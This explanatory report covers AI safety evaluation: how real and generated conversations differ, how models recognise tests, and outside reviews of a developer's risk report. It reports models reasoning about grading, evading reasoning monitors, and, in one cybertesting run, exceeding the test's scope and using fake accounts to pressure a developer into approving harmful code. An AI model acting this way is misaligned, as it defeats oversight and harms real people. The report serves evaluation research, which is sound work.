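Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to test for serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Fifteen models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 checked the answers for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of them also had Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

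This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave when more is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary faults such as making things up or complying too readily. Some of the agreement may also arise because newer models tend to do better on both. Only OpenAI's models had real-use rates to check against, so for the other companies' models the result shows only that two tests agree.

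### When the users are generated too

In many safety tests, a language model also plays the user. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua found a large difference between generated and real users when they tried to train a model at Stanford to respond as people do on Reddit. They trained one copy on 10,000 model-written responses and another on about 10,000 responses from real users, using the same algorithm and amount of computation. The reward measured how close the model's response was in meaning to the one in the data. It rose steadily on the generated responses but barely rose on the real ones, so a researcher who had looked only at the generated data would have thought the method worked.

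To explain this, they measured how predictable each kind of response was to Qwen3-8B, an open model that had not been trained on either dataset. For a response of T tokens, the measure is

(1/T) × [ ln p(token 1) + … + ln p(token T) ],

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. An average of −0.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 61% per token, and an average of −3 to 5%. Responses written by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable to Qwen as Qwen's own, although another company had built that model. Real responses were less predictable and varied much more. To a post asking whether social media and politics were ruining its readers' lives, the models agreed or disagreed for much the same few reasons, while many people mocked the question or discussed how Reddit works.

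Wu and Khatua conclude that training on generated responses keeps a model within the range of text that language models already produce. Their measurements support this, but the flat reward on real data may also have another cause. People's responses to a post vary so much that even a perfect imitation of Reddit's users would often differ from the one response a particular person wrote, so the reward could stay low even if the model were learning. The experiment also covers only one kind of task. Wu and Khatua suggest that more varied prompts or a few real examples might improve the generated data.

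Safety tests with generated users will probably miss some failures. For example, if a model fails mainly when users mock it or change the subject, these tests may never trigger the failure.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave differently there than in real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. One monitor checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the developers will grade, reward or monitor the model.

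| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay of real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Staged tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Staged tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy that judged the conversations is a discriminator, so its results give a lower limit on the total variation distance between tests and real use. For the scheming tests, this limit is 0.9999 − 0.0538, or about 0.95. Even if a model never misbehaved in these tests, the total variation bound could not rule out misbehavior in about 95% of real conversations. The actual rate is surely far lower, but showing that requires other evidence.

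The judgments depended largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Developers can remove such cues, just as they can compress real and generated images in the same way, but other cues may remain.

Because real and generated images were easy to tell apart, researchers could train a classifier that was almost perfect on generated images and wrong about nearly every real one. By analogy, a language model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well in tests and badly in use. This is only an inference about what is possible, since researchers trained the image classifier to fail on real images, and no developer would knowingly reward a language model for misbehaving with real users. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour outside honeypot-like scenarios suggests that a milder form of this difference can arise without such a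 reward.

Researchers have observed that models often recognise tests, and that this sometimes appears to affect what they do. In Williams and colleagues' study, monitors more often judged that the recognition had influenced the model's decisions in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. None of the measurements in the table shows a model behaving well in tests and badly in use.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so interprets similar scores as a decline.

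A good test result is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test, as with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave the model difficult hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden way to obtain the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the forbidden way in most runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in about half of the runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. It may have avoided the forbidden way because it had better values, because it suspected a trap, or both. The runs without such reasoning don't settle the question, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. A few days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its account of these limits, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

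Models also misbehave in tests, sometimes with real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these actions included using fake accounts to press a developer to approve harmful code.

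The test produced 9 failures in 43 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36% for the failure rate, but only for that test under those conditions. XenoSpectrum also reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains this. A lower failure rate is consistent with either explanation.

### An outside review of a developer's safety case

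Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to 15 July and rates the risk that they will cause a catastrophe through misalignment as low, one step above the "very low" of its previous report. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that is present in most situations. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and a direct assessment of their behaviour. For misalignment that appears only in some situations, it relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards. It also lists weaknesses in its own case, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

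METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

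If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters little whether it behaves the same way in tests and in use. But this argument assumes that the model did not hide its abilities during testing, and it must be made again for each more capable model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

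Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

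### What a deployment check must record

A count of failures in real use supports a population guarantee only if the developer records enough to identify the population and the possible error:

1. **The population.** State the product, the dates and everyone left out. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others, so their rates do not cover these.
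2. **The sample.** Record how the conversations were chosen and whether the rate is per answer, conversation or user. Many answers to one user are not independent trials.
3. **The system.** Record the model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards, and every change to them. In Williams and colleagues' data, failure rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next.
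4. **The grader.** Fix the definition of a failure before counting, and use human labels to estimate how many failures the grader misses.
5. **The count.** Report the number of conversations, the number of failures and the confidence level.
6. **Failures outside the list.** A fixed set of categories can't count a failure that nobody has thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, looks for these by having a model examine how users respond to its answers.

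Suppose a developer samples 200,000 independent conversations and the grader flags 4 failures. With 95% confidence, the rate of flagged failures is at most 0.0046%. If the grader misses up to half of all failures, the limit on the true rate doubles to 0.0092%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that limit is about 920 failures a day.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 2% chance of appearing in this sample. Developers therefore need staged tests to look for rare and serious failures, even though such tests can't measure how often those failures happen.
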